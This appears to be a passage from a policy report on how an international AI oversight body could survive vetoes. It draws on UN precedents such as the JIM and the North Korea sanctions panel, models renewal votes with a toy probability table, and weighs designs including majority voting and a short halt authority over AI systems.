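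Other permanent members have ended or interrupted missions. In February 1999 China vetoed the extension of a UN force of more than 1,100 troops in Macedonia. China's ambassador said that Macedonia was at peace and that such missions should not be open-ended, according to IPS (1999). The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) links the veto to Macedonia's recognition of Taiwan. In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted immunity for its peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court. It allowed a renewal two weeks later, after the Council granted a one-year exemption. Neither dispute was about the mission's performance. An AI body could likewise close over a dispute about Taiwan or chip exports.

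### A toy example of yearly renewals

Suppose an oversight body has five members and needs renewal every year. Each member has a 5% chance of blocking renewal, independently of the others. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real body. If a single objection is enough to block renewal, the body survives one vote only if none of the five objects, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The probability that it survives ten votes is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

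Now suppose ending the body takes three of the five votes. The chance that at least three members object in a given year is about 0.12%, so the body has about a 99% chance of surviving ten years.

The weak assumption is that members object independently. Allies tend to object together, and they object when a finding hurts one of them. The table shows the chance of surviving ten yearly votes when that assumption is changed.

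| Assumption | One member can end the body | Ending it takes three of five |
|---|---|---|
| Each member objects independently, 5% a year | 8% | 99% |
| Three members always vote together, 5% a year; the other two are independent | 21% | 60% |
| One finding in the ten years makes the accused member certain to object that year; otherwise 5% each | 0% | 98% |
| As above, but two allies always vote with the accused member | 0% | 0% |

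Majority voting protects the body well against one angry member but not against an angry majority, so a small body whose members are in fixed alliances gains less from it than a large one with many uncommitted governments.

The North Korea panel shows how far the first assumption is from real voting. If each of the five permanent members had a constant 5% chance of vetoing each renewal, the panel would have had about a 3% chance of surviving 14 renewals. It survived all 14, then failed in the year after it began reporting on Russia. The risk of a veto was probably close to zero for most of the panel's life and very high at the end. A good record of renewals is therefore weak evidence that a body is safe if it has not yet accused a member that can close it.

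The timing of the vetoes is evidence to use with caution. Panels often deliver their final reports shortly before their mandates run out, so any veto of a renewal is likely to follow a report. The change in whom the North Korea panel was investigating is better evidence than the few weeks between its report and the veto.

### Designs that might outlast an objection

The table shows how each design would have affected the JIM in November 2017, when 11 of the Council's 15 members voted to renew it for a year and Russia vetoed the renewal.

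| Design | Nearest precedent | Effect on the JIM | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | Sanctions on North Korea; the IIIM | It continues | One member can veto its closure |
| Renewal settled before findings are known | Single terms for judges | It continues for longer, then closes | Members commit before they can judge its work |
| Majority voting in a treaty body | The OPCW; the cluster munitions treaty | It continues, since 11 of 15 is over two-thirds | Great powers may stay out |
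| Findings issued without a vote | The JIM and the IIT | None, because it already had this | Members may feel less bound by the findings |
| Secure funding | The OPCW's 2018 budget vote, in part | None on its own | Less control over waste |
| Evidence held in several places | The OPCW's transfer of files to the IIIM | It closes, but a successor starts with its files | More chances of leaks |
| A coalition without the objector | The team now monitoring North Korea | It closes, and others continue the work | Less access and authority |

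A body with no end date is the hardest to close, which is also the objection to it. France, Britain or the United States alone could have vetoed the closure of an open-ended JIM against the wishes of the other 14 members, even after it had become useless or biased. A compromise would be to let a large majority close the body, with no member able to veto the decision.

The early vote on the JIM in October 2017 still came too late to separate renewal from the findings, because most governments could already guess them. Judges of the International Criminal Court have better protection because they serve a single nine-year term, so no government can deny them a second one over a judgment. A political body could come close to this if it voted on each year's mandate a year in advance. Under that rule, a veto in November 2017 would have closed the JIM in November 2018, leaving a gap of seven months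 instead of 19 before its replacement began work.

Majority voting has a precedent outside the OPCW. In 2007, governments frustrated by the consensus rule in existing talks began separate negotiations on cluster munitions, called the Oslo Process. They agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, included civil society groups and allowed votes. According to Tefera and colleagues, 111 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since. Tefera and colleagues argue that the treaty still damages the reputation of governments that use cluster munitions. An AI treaty made this way could miss the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Members that make chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands and Japan, would have some leverage over those two countries but could face retaliation.

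Letting investigators publish without a vote is probably the easiest protection to provide. The North Korea panel had only part of this protection, because Russia and China could keep violations by their own companies out of public UN reports, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). In 2024 China also wanted the sanctions committee to endorse each report before it went to the Council. The draft AI treaty would give its members similar control over findings. The danger is that, without a vote, no hostile reader checks the work before it is published. Investigators can reduce this danger by showing a draft to the accused government and printing its answer.

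A body's funding and evidence need separate protection, since a member that cannot close the body can still cut off its money. Paying for several years in advance would prevent this but make a wasteful body harder to discipline. Keeping copies of AI evidence abroad would be useful but dangerous, because the files might contain trade secrets or the model itself. Developers could instead deposit a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The fingerprint would expose tampering without revealing the contents, but could not restore a deleted log.

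### Continuing without the objector

After the North Korea panel closed, 11 governments, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024. Its first report came out in May 2025, 13 months after the panel's mandate lapsed, a gap less than half as long as the one after the JIM. Russia and China cannot close the team or edit its reports. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published in September, estimates how many North Koreans were working in Russia and China in breach of UN sanctions. Before publication, the team notified 35 countries and offered them a chance to respond.

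The team's information comes from its member governments and open sources. It can check little for itself, so its estimate of the number of workers runs from 35,600 to 101,280. The UN panel never had free access to North Korea either, so the coalition lost less access than an AI body would if it could no longer enter American or Chinese data centres.

The coalition also has less standing. Some Council members appear to feel that it lacks the authority of a body the Council created, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). North Korea called its work illegal and said no third party may investigate North Korea's dealings with other countries, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). North Korea would probably have rejected a UN report as well, so the doubts of neutral governments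 matter more. 38 North expected these governments to avoid the coalition for fear of seeming to side with the West, and thought the coalition's members might go easy on China to protect their trade.

Governments can still act on the findings. In October 2026 the team's members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But the 11 governments treat the team as second best. Their *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, published by the British foreign ministry, asked the Council to restore the old panel at its former strength.

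### The case for keeping vetoes

Great powers may refuse to join a body whose decisions they cannot veto. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. It would have given an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear activities and allowed no state to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to research that Hatz reviews. China could see an AI treaty the same way if American companies were ahead when it took effect. A veto would assure China that other members could not turn the rules against it later.

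The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives none of them a veto. This is only partial evidence that they would accept an AI agreement without one, because by the 1990s they were willing to give up chemical weapons, and none of them is willing to give up AI. The failure of the Baruch Plan is not clear evidence that major powers insist on a veto either, because the Soviet Union was already building its own bomb in 1946 and might have refused a version with a veto too.

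Another argument for vetoes is that strong oversight is rare, so a body with a veto may be the only kind available. Tefera and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The JIM partly supports this argument, since it attributed six attacks even though Russia was able to close it. But the vetoes in the AI draft also cover inspections and findings, so such a body might never attribute anything to the United States or China.

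The most practical reason for a veto is that it can help inspectors gain access. Syria let in the JIM, which Russia had voted for, but not the OPCW team that replaced it. An AI inspector would likewise be unable to enter a data centre without the host government's consent. However, this access may last only until the findings become unwelcome. A government can also withdraw access without a veto, as Iran did in 2021.

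A veto can also stop a biased finding. The Russian and Chinese experts on the North Korea panel challenged their colleagues' work, and 38 North quotes one view that this "made the final consensus more powerful". That is a good reason to include experts from rival countries and publish their dissents, but a weaker reason to give their governments a veto, which would block an accurate finding as easily as a biased one.

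The argument for vetoes is strongest for halt authority, the power to order an AI system shut down. No body in the Syrian case had a comparable power. The JIM could only identify who was responsible for an attack, and a government could publicly dispute a wrong finding. A shutdown order could cost a company billions, and a majority hostile to China or the United States might use one to cripple a rival, so a government has good reason to want a veto. But if the developer's own government holds the veto, the body cannot stop systems built in its most powerful member states.

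One way to divide the risk would be to let technical staff order a short halt without a vote, but require a large majority, not counting the developer's government, to extend it. A mistaken order would then expire on its own, and no single member could end a justified one early. The United States or China might still refuse to sign such a treaty, or ignore the order, since the inspectors would not control the power supply.
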